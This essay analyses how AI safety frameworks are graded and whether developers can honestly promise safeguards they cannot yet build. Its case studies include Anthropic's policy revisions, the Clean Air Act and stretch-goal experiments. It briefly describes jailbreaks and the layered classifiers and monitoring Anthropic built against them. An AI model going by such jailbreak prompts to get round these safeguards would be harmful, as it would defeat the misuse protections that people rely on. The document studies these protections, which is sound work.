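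An out-of-reach safeguard does lose marks on other criteria. SaferAI also scored the security measures in each framework. Amazon led with 74 per cent for nearly three pages of detail, including its encryption standards. Anthropic and OpenAI each got 40 per cent because they described the measures for one level of capability in detail and only outlined those for the next. Companies also had to show in advance that their measures were strong enough, and none scored above 50 per cent for that. A developer can't give details of security that nobody has designed, or show that it would work, but it loses the same marks as a developer that has the details and chose not to publish them.

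Naming a safeguard without describing it can slightly lower a framework's score. G42 got 50 per cent for its measures against misuse because it gave details for three of its four capability levels and none for the highest. It would probably have scored better on that criterion if it had left out the highest level, though it might have lost marks elsewhere for a less complete set of thresholds.

One of SaferAI's criteria gives a company some credit for having a plan to develop evidence, as its models become more capable, that they will behave as intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each scored 25 per cent on it because they stated an intention without explaining how they would achieve it. A developer that published a detailed research plan would presumably score higher, even if the science did not exist yet.

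Pause clauses fall under a separate criterion. Four companies shared the top score of 50 per cent:

- OpenAI would halt development at its Critical level, but did not cover models already in use.
- Anthropic committed to pausing training, with weaker language about deployed models.
- Meta would stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe.
- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

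It is hard to see why xAI's "may" deserves as much as the others, given SaferAI's stated preference for firm language.

SaferAI's overall score is a weighted average, so a company can earn marks for a strict security requirement without earning any for a pause clause, and a reader could not tell this from the total.

The published scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for version 2.2 of its framework, and version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has a different structure. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a roadmap of safety goals. SaferAI also keeps a set of ratings online, most recently updated as of July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

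### The AI Safety Index leaves it to the panel

The Future of Life Institute graded safety frameworks in the fourth edition of its index, published in July 2026, using SaferAI's four headings and evidence SaferAI had collected, but not SaferAI's scores. Each member of the institute's expert panel decided how much weight to give each heading, and the institute averaged their grades. Panel members grade against an absolute standard, so every company could in principle get an A, or every company an F.

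| Company | Index grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 | SaferAI score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | C- | 21% |
| xAI | D | 16% |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No framework to score |
| Z.ai | D- | No framework to score |
| DeepSeek | F | No framework to score |
| Mistral | F | No framework to score |

The two graders agree fairly well on the order, but a reader would take very different messages from a B- and a 34 per cent. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai received grades for safety frameworks even though neither company has published one. The Future of Life Institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, so a company can get a grade in this category without promising anything in a framework.

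None of the four headings covers feasibility. The closest is risk treatment, under which panel members judge whether companies "implement" a comprehensive set of safeguards. On a literal reading, a panel member could mark down a company that had promised SL5 and not built it. But the panel would struggle to confirm this, since the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights. It also cannot check companies' claims independently, and has to assume their official reports are true.

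The panel does look beyond the text of the frameworks where it can. In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers saw a persistent gap between the companies' published frameworks and what they did. In 2026 reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause, which in their view had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute recommends that Anthropic reverse its change to the pause promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put anything durable in its place.

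The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so it is unclear how much this retreat lowered the companies' grades. Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework, and its overall grade stayed at C+. The panel's evidence ended on 3 June 2026, two months before OpenAI paused its largest training run, so the grades do not reflect what a company did when its own requirements began to constrain it.

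The index therefore has no settled way to score out-of-reach promises. One panel member might admire a company for stating what a dangerous model would require, while another might dismiss the statement as unrealistic. Averaging their grades would hide the disagreement.

### One promise under three methods

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. A realistic test case is a hypothetical developer that applies the same rule to SL5. If one of its models can automate AI research, the developer must protect the model's weights to SL5 or pause.

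None of the three graders has scored this exact wording, but the promise's likely effect on a grade follows from each grader's method. The table starts with the bare requirement and then changes one thing at a time. A sound grading rule would not raise a developer's grade for either of the changes in the last two rows.

| The developer... | Alaga and colleagues | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute |
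|---|---|---|---|
| Requires SL5, with no pause clause | Credibility rises and feasibility falls | Score rises for a clear requirement, with little for measures or proof | Depends on the panel |
| Adds a pause clause | Feasibility rises on one reading of the criterion, and compliance becomes the main doubt | Score rises on a separate criterion | Grade probably rises, since reviewers criticised companies that weakened such clauses |
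| Adds a funded plan | Feasibility rises through competence and resources | Score rises if the framework describes the measures in more detail | Depends on the panel, which usually can't see security budgets |
| Deletes the SL5 requirement | Feasibility rises and credibility falls, so the result depends on how the grader combines them | Score usually falls | Grade probably falls |
| Makes the requirement stricter, with no plan | Credibility may rise and feasibility falls | Score can rise if the new wording is more specific | Depends on the panel |

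## Do out-of-reach targets speed up safety work?

Marking down an SL5 promise assumes that the promise does little good until someone can keep it. People who favour leniency think it does good as soon as the developer publishes it, because it sets a research agenda, states what safety requires rather than what is convenient, and signals intent to staff, rivals and regulators. They add that marking such promises down would reward developers that promise only what is easy.

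Holden Karnofsky held a similar view in 2023, when he worked with METR to develop the idea of these frameworks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls that he already doubted any company could protect its weights from states if very powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the requirement anyway because he expected companies to object to anything truly impossible, thought some goals might turn out easier than they looked, and wanted the industry to agree that the protection was desirable and start work on it. He now works at Anthropic and led the revision that dropped the requirement.

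Naming a target can organise research. RAND described SL5 in 2024, and within a year a task force had begun designing it, although RAND is not a developer and had promised nothing. A developer can also say what safety requires without promising to provide it. Anthropic now does this through industry-wide recommendations, which are safeguards it thinks every developer should adopt but does not promise to adopt alone. The research agenda and the frank description of the danger are therefore reasons to publish a requirement, but they are reasons to promise it only if the promise makes people work faster.

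The worry about easy promises applies more directly to graders, because a developer that loses marks for a hard promise can win them back by deleting or weakening it. Anthropic chose not to make its ASL-4 and ASL-5 tiers easy to meet, because doing so would "undermine the intended spirit" of its policy, but a strict grader might have given the easier version a better mark.

Under Alaga and colleagues' rubric, a developer can raise its feasibility mark by hiring security engineers, which takes years, or by promising less, which is much faster and may lose it no more credibility than it gains. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria give no specific guidance on which commitments are desirable, so a developer with an F for feasibility would not learn from the grade whether to spend more or promise less.

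A developer can also make a promise easier to keep, without changing the safeguard, by raising the capability threshold that triggers it. The scoring by Stelling and colleagues misses thresholds that are set too high, so strict marking of safeguards might lead developers to raise thresholds instead, and graders would not notice.

### What happened at Anthropic

Anthropic hoped its policy would work as a forcing function, a public target that makes an organisation prioritise work it would otherwise put off. Karnofsky began advising the company on the policy about a year after its first version and joined full time in January 2025. His account covers one target Anthropic met, one its staff understood in two different ways, and one nobody knew how to approach.

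Anthropic met the target for filters against misuse. In October 2024 it published a non-binding plan with four layers: controls on who could use the model and how, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Its teams were already building these layers, and it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

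According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Much of the remaining difficulty was coordinating a large company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap and fast. Other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests being blocked, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and make sure that partners offering Claude on other platforms ran the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities and their own ideas about what was dangerous. Because the policy made resistance to jailbreaks a company goal, the Responsible Scaling Officer could meet regularly with the departments involved and coordinate their work.

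The policy also led Anthropic to publish a report on how it met the standard. Karnofsky says that when staff considered changing the filters, someone would often point out they would have to explain the change in the next update. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models this robust without something like the policy. He is less sure the result justified the effort, and concedes that the researchers might have done something more useful with their time.

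ASL-3 security was a less clear case. Some employees thought the standard required Anthropic to stop even technically sophisticated staff with authorised access to the weights from stealing them. Karnofsky considers that unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such insiders. Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably met this less demanding interpretation even without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders explicitly.

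Karnofsky says the target still led Anthropic to expand its security team's capacity faster and work harder on protecting weights. But he worries that this drew attention away from the many small, unglamorous fixes that protect a company against all kinds of attack. If he is right, a target can slow other work that matters as much.

The urgency disappeared with ASL-4, the next tier. Anthropic's staff generally understood that it would mean protecting weights from state-backed programmes, and perhaps making the filters resist them too. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve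 security gradually and hope that the requirement did not apply soon.

The ASL-4 target also put pressure on the people judging how dangerous the models were. If they found that a model had crossed the threshold, the policy would require Anthropic to slow down or stop. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result. In February 2026, however, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out even AI R&D-4, the threshold below AI R&D-5, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. An out-of-reach safeguard can therefore do harm before any model needs it, because it gives the developer an incentive to overlook signs that a model has become dangerous.

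### How much one insider's account can prove

Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable, and when reaching it would clearly improve safety. By analogy, he would run a faster five-kilometre race trying to beat his own record than trying to beat the world record. On this view, Anthropic went wrong by working out what would make the risk low and adopting that as its plan without checking whether it could carry it out.

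This is the most detailed public evidence on the question, but it comes only from Karnofsky, who had been pushing for the revision since February 2025. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and a commenter on his post complained that other readers had ignored his financial interest. He supports the claim about the filters with his "strong impression" of why the company prioritized them, and nobody knows what Anthropic would have built without the policy.

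Some of what Karnofsky says goes against his interest, which makes it more believable. He admits that the old policy put pressure on risk assessment, takes responsibility for past mistakes, and credits the old policy with a success that critics can use against the new one. GovAI also considers the problem of perverse incentives real, although it relies partly on his account. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of Anthropic who wants it to stop building more capable models, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" for what the company was trying to do, in an exchange reprinted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Habryka and Karnofsky therefore agree that the company could not meet the target while keeping pace with its rivals, but disagree about which it should have given up.

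Karnofsky's explanation is also hard to confirm because ASL-4 was harder than ASL-3 and Anthropic had left it largely undefined. Engineers might have started work on a system that would take five years if they had a detailed specification, but they can do little with the goal of resisting states. The urgency may have faded partly because the target was vague, and we cannot tell from Anthropic's experience how much was due to vagueness and how much to difficulty. A grader who blames only the difficulty might discourage detailed long-term plans that no company has yet tried.

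### What rivals and governments copied

The claim about signalling has more support, at least for safeguards within reach. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic says that some other companies have built classifiers like its own to guard against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require frameworks.

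Karnofsky says that governments have not come close to passing any regulation that requires ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain conditions. In his experience, officials care a lot about whether companies can adopt a practice without slowing the industry down, so they are more willing to require what companies already do. If so, a modest promise that a developer keeps may do more for future law than a demanding one it can't keep.

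The goal of state-proof security did spread to other companies' documents, including G42's, but outsiders cannot tell whether the wording led to any work. Withdrawing such a commitment can also discourage other companies from making it. After Anthropic moved its SL4 security requirement into its industry-wide recommendations, Mowshowitz asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

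### Laws that required what nobody could build

Governments have sometimes deliberately set standards that industry could not meet with existing technology, a strategy that Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, call technology forcing. Equitable Growth (2016), a Washington research group, says the Clean Air Act of 1970 is probably the most famous American example. The Act required carmakers to cut emissions from new cars by 90 per cent between 1971 and 1976, according to *Enforcing the Clean Air Act of 1970*.

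MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* recounts that lawmakers knew the technology did not exist. Most of them thought the industry would develop it only under pressure. Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, made the same argument in 1970, saying that buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars, so the government had to shape the market. The target did change what engineers worked on. Manufacturers had concentrated on capturing the exhaust, but they then began to reconsider how engines burn fuel, according to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*.

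Carmakers missed the deadline, but by the mid-1970s they had cut pollution substantially and met interim limits, with the help of catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postponed the final limits, and Congress reset them in 1977. MECA is a trade association for companies that make emission controls, so it has reason to admire a law that created its members' market. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* is less flattering about the Act as a whole and describes missed standards, postponed deadlines and long court disputes. A grader who had marked the car limits for feasibility in 1970 would have had to fail them and would have been right about the deadline, but Americans still got much cleaner cars.

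The Act let the head of the EPA suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them, a provision that Vinsel calls a safety valve in *Establishing the State of the Art*. To decide whether to do so, the agency made its own assessment of the technology and held hearings between 1972 and 1975, so it did not have to take the carmakers' word for what was possible. Gerard and Lave, who compared the emissions rules with American car safety rules, argue that how regulators implement such policies strongly affects whether new technology develops and spreads.

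In 1990 California's air regulator required large carmakers to make zero-emission vehicles 2 per cent of the cars they sold in the state from 1998, rising to 10 per cent in 2003. In practice this meant battery-powered cars, and batteries at the time were expensive and gave a short range. In 1996 the regulator dropped the quotas for the years before 2003, and it later let carmakers meet part of the remaining quota with very clean petrol cars and hybrids.

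Both rules had legal force, and regulators relaxed both. Under the federal limits, though, halving a car's emissions still helped, and officials could measure the reduction at the exhaust pipe. California required zero emissions, so its rule gave little credit for partial progress until the state changed it to count cars that came close. Partial progress on weight security is useful, as it was under the federal limits, because a company that reaches SL4 on the way to SL5 is better protected than one at SL3. But that progress is harder to measure than emissions, because a company can't easily tell how it would fare against a state that has not yet attacked it.

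### Stretch goals

Companies also set themselves targets they don't know how to meet, which managers call stretch goals. Advocates argue that these goals make organisations less complacent and push people to look for new methods. Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, point out that advocates usually rely on success stories chosen after the fact. Citing Anthropic's filters as proof that demanding safety promises work has the same problem.

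To test the idea, Gary and colleagues ran two experiments in which people managed a simulated airline. In the first, 134 managers on an executive business course played in teams. The researchers randomly gave each team one of two targets for total profit over ten simulated years. The moderate target was $60 million, based on the median result in earlier trials, and the stretch target was $315 million, based on the 90th percentile. Each team could play three times, and the researchers compared last-round results for the 39 teams that completed all three rounds with usable data.

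A few teams with the stretch target did extremely well, but the median team made only $6 million, compared with more than $110 million for the median team with the moderate target. The results varied so widely that neither this difference nor the difference in average profit was statistically significant. The researchers found no general benefit from stretch goals.

In the second experiment, 59 students played individually and earned bonuses for meeting their targets. Again the stretch target did not significantly change median or average profit, but profits varied more than four times as much. Relative to that variation, students with the stretch target did significantly worse. Gary and colleagues also asked the students to rate their commitment to their targets from 0 to 10. The two groups started at similar levels, but before the last round commitment had fallen to 4.0 among students with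 the stretch target, compared with 6.1 among the others. Students who had fallen further short of their target were less committed to it.

Staff at Anthropic seem to have reacted to ASL-4 in much the same way. The comparison is loose, since the experiments tested students playing an airline game for a few dollars, not security engineers. But SL5 is a more extreme target than the stretch target in the experiments, which some players had reached in the trials. No company has reached SL5.

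In a 2011 theoretical paper that Gary and colleagues summarise, Sitkin and colleagues argued that stretch goals do the most harm to organisations that perform poorly and have few resources to spare, and that these organisations are also the most likely to adopt them. Among AI developers, the most worrying case would be a company with a small security team that promises to withstand state attackers.

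A few great successes and many disappointments may be a good result in research, because one company can invent a better way to detect poisoned training data and every other company can copy it. They are not a good result in protecting model weights, because a thief needs to find only one poorly defended company with an equally capable model.

### The penalty behind the target

A carmaker that sold cars in breach of the federal limits risked a fine of up to $10,000 per car, more than most new cars cost at the time, whereas airline players who missed their target lost at most a bonus. The California rule shows that a legal penalty is not enough if the regulator would rather withdraw the target than enforce it, but a voluntary pledge to meet the federal limits probably would not have produced the same effort.

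Under Anthropic's old policy, the penalty for a late safeguard was a pause. This was a believable threat for ASL-3, because the company knew roughly what it had to build and a delay might have held up a product by months. For ASL-4, the same clause could have stopped the company for years. Karnofsky does not believe such a policy would make any leading AI company pause unilaterally for long. If Anthropic's staff shared his view, the clause gave them little reason to hurry. Safeguards that are further out of reach imply longer pauses, which people are less likely to believe will happen.

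Karnofsky instead thinks that most of the policy's force came from everyone at Anthropic knowing that its leaders had publicly endorsed a goal, so anyone who put the goal at risk met resistance. In his view, the prospect of embarrassment, annoyed executives and worse performance reviews can create much of the same pressure, so he hopes that a roadmap of non-binding goals will work. GovAI, by contrast, argues that the pause commitment meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation. The success of ASL-3 fits both views, because Anthropic would have faced both embarrassment and a delay if it had failed.

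The Clean Air Act suggests how to keep a penalty believable when the target is out of reach. Congress let the EPA investigate and then extend the deadline one year at a time, while carmakers met achievable interim limits. The EPA therefore didn't have to choose between shutting down the car industry and abandoning the limits. A safety framework could similarly require SL3, then SL4, then SL5 at successive thresholds, with a short pause if the company is late for any of them.

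The law also applied to every carmaker, so none fell behind a competitor by obeying it. A developer that pauses under its own framework has no such protection, as OpenAI complained after its September pause.

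## Is it dishonest to promise a safeguard that cannot yet be built?

A promise can speed up safety work and still be dishonest. Suppose a developer's framework promises SL5 security for any model that can automate AI research, while its security staff doubt that the company can reach that level in time. Readers who later learn of the doubt will feel deceived. Philosophers have worked out in some detail when such readers would be right to feel this way, mostly using examples about lovers and smokers.

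### What a sincere promise requires

The usual test of a sincere promise, from John Searle's 1969 book *Speech Acts*, is whether the speaker intends to do what he promises. A developer passes if it means to build SL5, however poor the odds. But even on fairly undemanding accounts of intention, such as R. Jay Wallace's, intending to do something requires believing it is possible. A company whose engineers have told it that SL5 cannot exist by 2027 therefore can't sincerely promise SL5 by 2027. Most developers could truthfully say they think SL5 is possible at some point, though, so almost any promise without a date would pass this test.

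In *Belief and Difficult Action*, the philosopher Berislav Marušić (2012) argues that a sincere promiser must believe that he will keep his word. "I promise to do it" makes the same promise as "I will do it, I promise", which contains a plain assertion, and nobody can sincerely assert what they don't believe. This creates a problem for anyone who promises something hard. Most ex-smokers try several times, often eight to ten, before they quit for good. A smoker who knows this and believes that he has smoked his last cigarette is ignoring the evidence, but one who doesn't believe it isn't serious about quitting. The problem remains even when the odds are fairly good. If a train has a 66 per cent chance of being on time, a passenger who simply believes that it will be on time has gone beyond the evidence.

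In *Moorean Promises*, Beddor sets a still higher standard, that people should promise only what they know they will do. His evidence is that it sounds absurd to say, "I promise to mow your lawn, but I don't know whether I will." It would sound just as absurd for a developer to write, "We will have SL5 security, but we don't know whether we will," though several companies could truthfully say they don't know.

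A principle usually traced to Kant, that "ought" implies "can", makes the problem worse. If nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and SL5 is impossible when the dangerous model arrives, then the developer has no duty to provide it then, and the promise lapses when people most need it. The developer can still be held responsible for choosing to make the promise and later choosing to train the model. It also cannot excuse itself by citing an impossibility it caused, for instance by never hiring the engineers. A pause clause avoids the difficulty, since a company can always stop.

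### Promising against the odds

*Promising against the Evidence* (Marušić 2013) defends some promises that the promiser may well break. When an action is up to us, Marušić argues, whether we can rationally believe we will do it depends partly on our reasons for doing it, and not only on evidence about how often people fail. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, he gives the example of a marathon that allocates places by lottery. A runner has an 80 per cent chance of getting a place and, if she gets one, an 80 per cent chance of running the race. She does not control the lottery, so she can promise to run only on condition that she gets a place. Running is up to her, so she should treat the 20 per cent chance of not running as a measure of how hard she must train, not as a forecast of her own failure. Marušić thinks nobody can commit to doing the impossible,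 because it is not up to anyone.

A developer that promises SL5 is uncertain both about what others will do and about what it will do itself. Chip makers may not deliver the hardware, and a government may refuse to vet staff, so the developer can promise SL5 only on condition that the hardware arrives and the staff are vetted. But the developer decides whether to pay for an isolated site, accept slower research, or stop training if the site is late. On Marušić's argument, it can honestly promise those things even if the industry's history suggests that it will give in to competitors. He would see something close to what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith in a chief executive who treated giving in as something to predict rather than decide.

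Karnofsky holds that no leading AI company would pause alone for long. An outside observer can treat that as a prediction, but if the leaders of such a company said it, they would partly be announcing a decision. Karnofsky also argues that a long unilateral pause would be a mistake for Anthropic. That is a reason for the decision, and critics can dispute it in a way they could not dispute a forecast.

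In *Promising to Try* (2015), Jason D'Cruz and Justin Kalef argue that Marušić is too permissive, because other people rely on promises. They imagine a man whose old car often fails to start. He should promise only to try to meet a friend at the station, so that the friend knows to plan for a taxi. Similarly, an Olympic luger cannot promise her daughter a gold medal, even if she gives everything. In their view, an outright promise signals that the act is within the promiser's power. Someone who promises against the usual odds needs evidence that she will do better than most, and a distinctive plan can supply it. On this view, a developer with a funded SL5 programme might honestly promise what a developer without one could not.

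Promising to try can also be deceptive. D'Cruz and Kalef describe a car salesman who takes a deposit on Friday and promises to "try" to hold the car until Monday, when hardly anything could stop him except his own wish to sell to a higher bidder. Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, objects that such promises disguise a choice as bad luck. A developer that promises to try to pause is much closer to the salesman than one that promises to try to detect poisoned training data, which could fail because the science may not arrive.

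### What readers were led to expect

T. M. Scanlon argues that breaking a promise is wrong because of the expectations the promise creates. On his account, someone who deliberately leads another person to expect an action, in order to give an assurance that person wants, must normally perform it unless that person releases them. By this standard, what a company says in interviews and recruiting conversations matters as well as the text of its safety framework. A company is also harder to release from a promise than a friend is, since nobody can release it on behalf of everyone who took a job, or stopped campaigning for a law, because of the framework.

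Other theories of promising lead to different conclusions about the same case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several, including the view that promising is a special power to create a duty. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. On Scanlon's account, Anthropic could hardly have wronged him, because he never expected it to keep its word. If promising is a power to create a duty, his disbelief makes no difference to whether the company broke a promise.

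### Four ways to write the sentence

A framework can present a safeguard as a promise, an aim, a prediction, or a claim about what safety requires. Here is the SL5 sentence in each form, where "such a model" means one that can automate AI research.

| Form | Sample sentence | Honest while SL5 is out of reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | "We will protect the weights of such a model to SL5." | No, if the developer knows or strongly suspects that it can't |
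| Promise with a pause clause | "We will protect them to SL5 or stop training and take the model offline." | Yes, if the developer means to stop |
| Aim | "We aim to reach SL5 before we train such a model." | Yes, if the developer is working towards it and thinks it possible |
| Prediction | "We expect to reach SL5 in 2029, probably after we have trained such a model." | Yes, if this matches its internal forecasts |
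| Claim about safety | "Keeping such a model from the most capable states takes SL5." | Yes, if the developer believes it |

Each of the honest versions leaves something out. A developer can miss an aim without breaking its word, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it tried. A prediction does not commit the company to do anything about a bad forecast. The claim about safety describes the danger but not the developer's plans, and a hurried reader who finds it in a company's own policy may mistake it for a promise.

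Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates some of these forms. According to GovAI, Anthropic promises to keep at least ASL-3 protections once its models reach the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It already keeps this promise. The policy also recommends that every developer above certain thresholds provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, which is a claim about safety. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" such recommendations, which is an aim. GovAI notes that the old policy presented some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments.

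### What had Anthropic promised?

People who agree on what the old policy's text said still disagree about whether it was a promise. Soon after the first version appeared, a critic complained in an online forum that it did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft it, answered that the conditions were "very clear". He pointed to a bolded sentence on the second page, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", which applied whenever the company could not comply with its own safety procedures. He said he couldn't see how anyone had read the policy and missed it.

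Another participant objected that the ASL-3 security measures were too easy, a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, so they would never really force it to stop. Hubinger conceded that this made the commitment relatively weak, but added that the measures still had to be in place before the model existed and that Anthropic had yet to write conditions for ASL-4. In his essay *RSPs are pauses done right*, he had argued that it helps to set conditions early, since people more readily accept strict conditions that will apply only to future models. But setting conditions early also makes it easier to accept one that one will later refuse to meet.

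Oliver Habryka gives the strongest case that Anthropic broke a promise. He says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast, so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka recalls employees saying that the company aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't. If he remembers correctly, they promised the out-of-reach safeguard together with a pause if the company failed to deliver it. He argues that the company benefited because critics who believed in the pause left its staff alone. He also says that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it wants.

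Most of those conversations were private, so outsiders have to take Habryka's word for them. But Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, supports part of the account. He wrote that much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, gave "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 does. He called this poor judgement and said he shared the blame. He also accepted that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. But he thought critics had taken Hubinger's forum comment out of context, and Hubinger agreed. Hubinger said in 2026 that he had claimed only that the policy drew its lines clearly, not that Anthropic would never redraw them. His original words allow this reading, although few people who read them in 2023 would have thought of it.

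Karnofsky argues that Anthropic never hid the possibility of change. The policy always allowed revision, and according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its text specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. METR's original proposal for such policies had recommended this flexibility, but also said that a developer using it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was no longer scaling safely. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a main goal, and that he expected a completely new kind of policy to change a great deal, as his other large projects had. He also says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans based on those promises. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky himself was clear and consistent throughout.

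However, the escape clause doesn't fully support this defence, because it applied only once a competitor had passed a threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz points out that the new policy leaves Anthropic free to reach the thresholds first. To justify the change, Anthropic had to rely on its general right to amend the policy, and if that right is enough, readers could conclude almost nothing from the word "commit". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, noted that people want commitments so that they can rely on them when circumstances turn unfavourable.

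Karnofsky also concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". This is a serious admission on Scanlon's account, but not a complete one, because his principle concerns expectations created on purpose. Habryka thinks the company knew it was creating that impression. Thomas instead describes early documents with "huge decision-critical ambiguities" and no agreed understanding of what a commitment was.

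Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on and made it harder to build trust in future, both with Anthropic and between companies and governments. He also thinks Anthropic was right to say so in advance rather than quietly rewrite the policy just before a release. Nobody he quotes wants Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would, but they do want it to accept the consequences of having said so. He and Habryka would like the company to replace "committed" with "intending" when it describes its new plans, which would turn those promises into aims. Mowshowitz rejected Thomas's proposed compromise, "committed to under this policy".

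Breaking a promise does not show that Anthropic made it dishonestly. Hubinger seems to have believed what he wrote, and he thought there was a reasonable chance that the security requirements would force a pause. It is more awkward that Version 2.2 called its required safeguards achievable, because Anthropic later said that it had doubted it could resist misuse by states on its own. Perhaps Anthropic meant that they were achievable with help from governments. If so, the policy's readers needed to know that, and how likely Anthropic thought the help was.

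### The missing probability

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI to end in disaster unless developers stop, published a broader version of this complaint in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, though the paper gives the views of Collman, Rogero and Brewer, not the institute's. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated between December 2023 and March 2025. They argue that a framework should answer several questions, including "What is the chance we cannot provide adequate mitigation?" None of the five described a process for assigning probabilities.

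Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that one of its models will be able to automate AI research by the end of 2028, and a 25 per cent chance that it will have SL5 by then. If the two are independent, the chance of having the model without the security is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 per cent. Readers can't see that risk if the developer's framework contains only a promise to have SL5. If it also included these estimates, they would see that the company has a nearly even chance of having to pause or break its word, and they could ask about its plans for a pause. Collman and colleagues note that Anthropic's first policy included a promise to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause, and that a later version left this out. Such financial preparation is better evidence that a developer is sincere about pausing than a pause clause is.

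A developer could object that any such number would be a guess and that critics would attack it. Collman and colleagues welcome the attacks, since people can correct an estimate only if someone has stated it. They point to NASA, which often publishes estimates of catastrophic failure along with the level of risk at which it would halt. Nobody has a record for automated AI research comparable to NASA's decades of flights and tests, so early figures would probably be poor. Still, a regulator would learn far more from a wide range, such as 10 to 60 per cent, than from a confident "will".

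Collman and colleagues also think companies avoid such estimates because honest ones would frighten investors and invite regulation. They expect honest figures to look terrible because they believe AI research is very likely to cause a disaster on the scale of extinction. Their point about the missing probability doesn't depend on that belief, since a developer that expects to have every safeguard on time could also give a probability.

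### Breaking one's own framework in California

California's SB 53 attaches legal consequences to some of these statements. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it implements or complies with that framework, or about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. The Act exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature lists both kinds of breach among the grounds for a civil penalty, whose size depends on severity, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The state's attorney general can seek the penalties, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains.

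The four forms carry different legal risks. A developer that promises SL5 and then trains the dangerous model without it has failed to comply with its framework, even if it made the promise in good faith, because the good-faith exemption covers misleading statements, not non-compliance. A developer that stated an aim would be much safer, provided it was pursuing that aim. A claim about what safety requires creates nothing to comply with, and a prediction would cause trouble mainly if the company's internal forecasts contradicted it.

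The law also makes it easy for developers to withdraw a promise. They must update the framework every year, as ZwillGen (2025) notes, and can change it at other times if they publish a justification. A company whose model was approaching the threshold could delete the SL5 requirement first and then comply with what remained. SB 53 therefore penalises a developer for leaving an undeliverable promise in place but not for withdrawing it in time. Withdrawal still has a drawback, since the company must explain itself in public.

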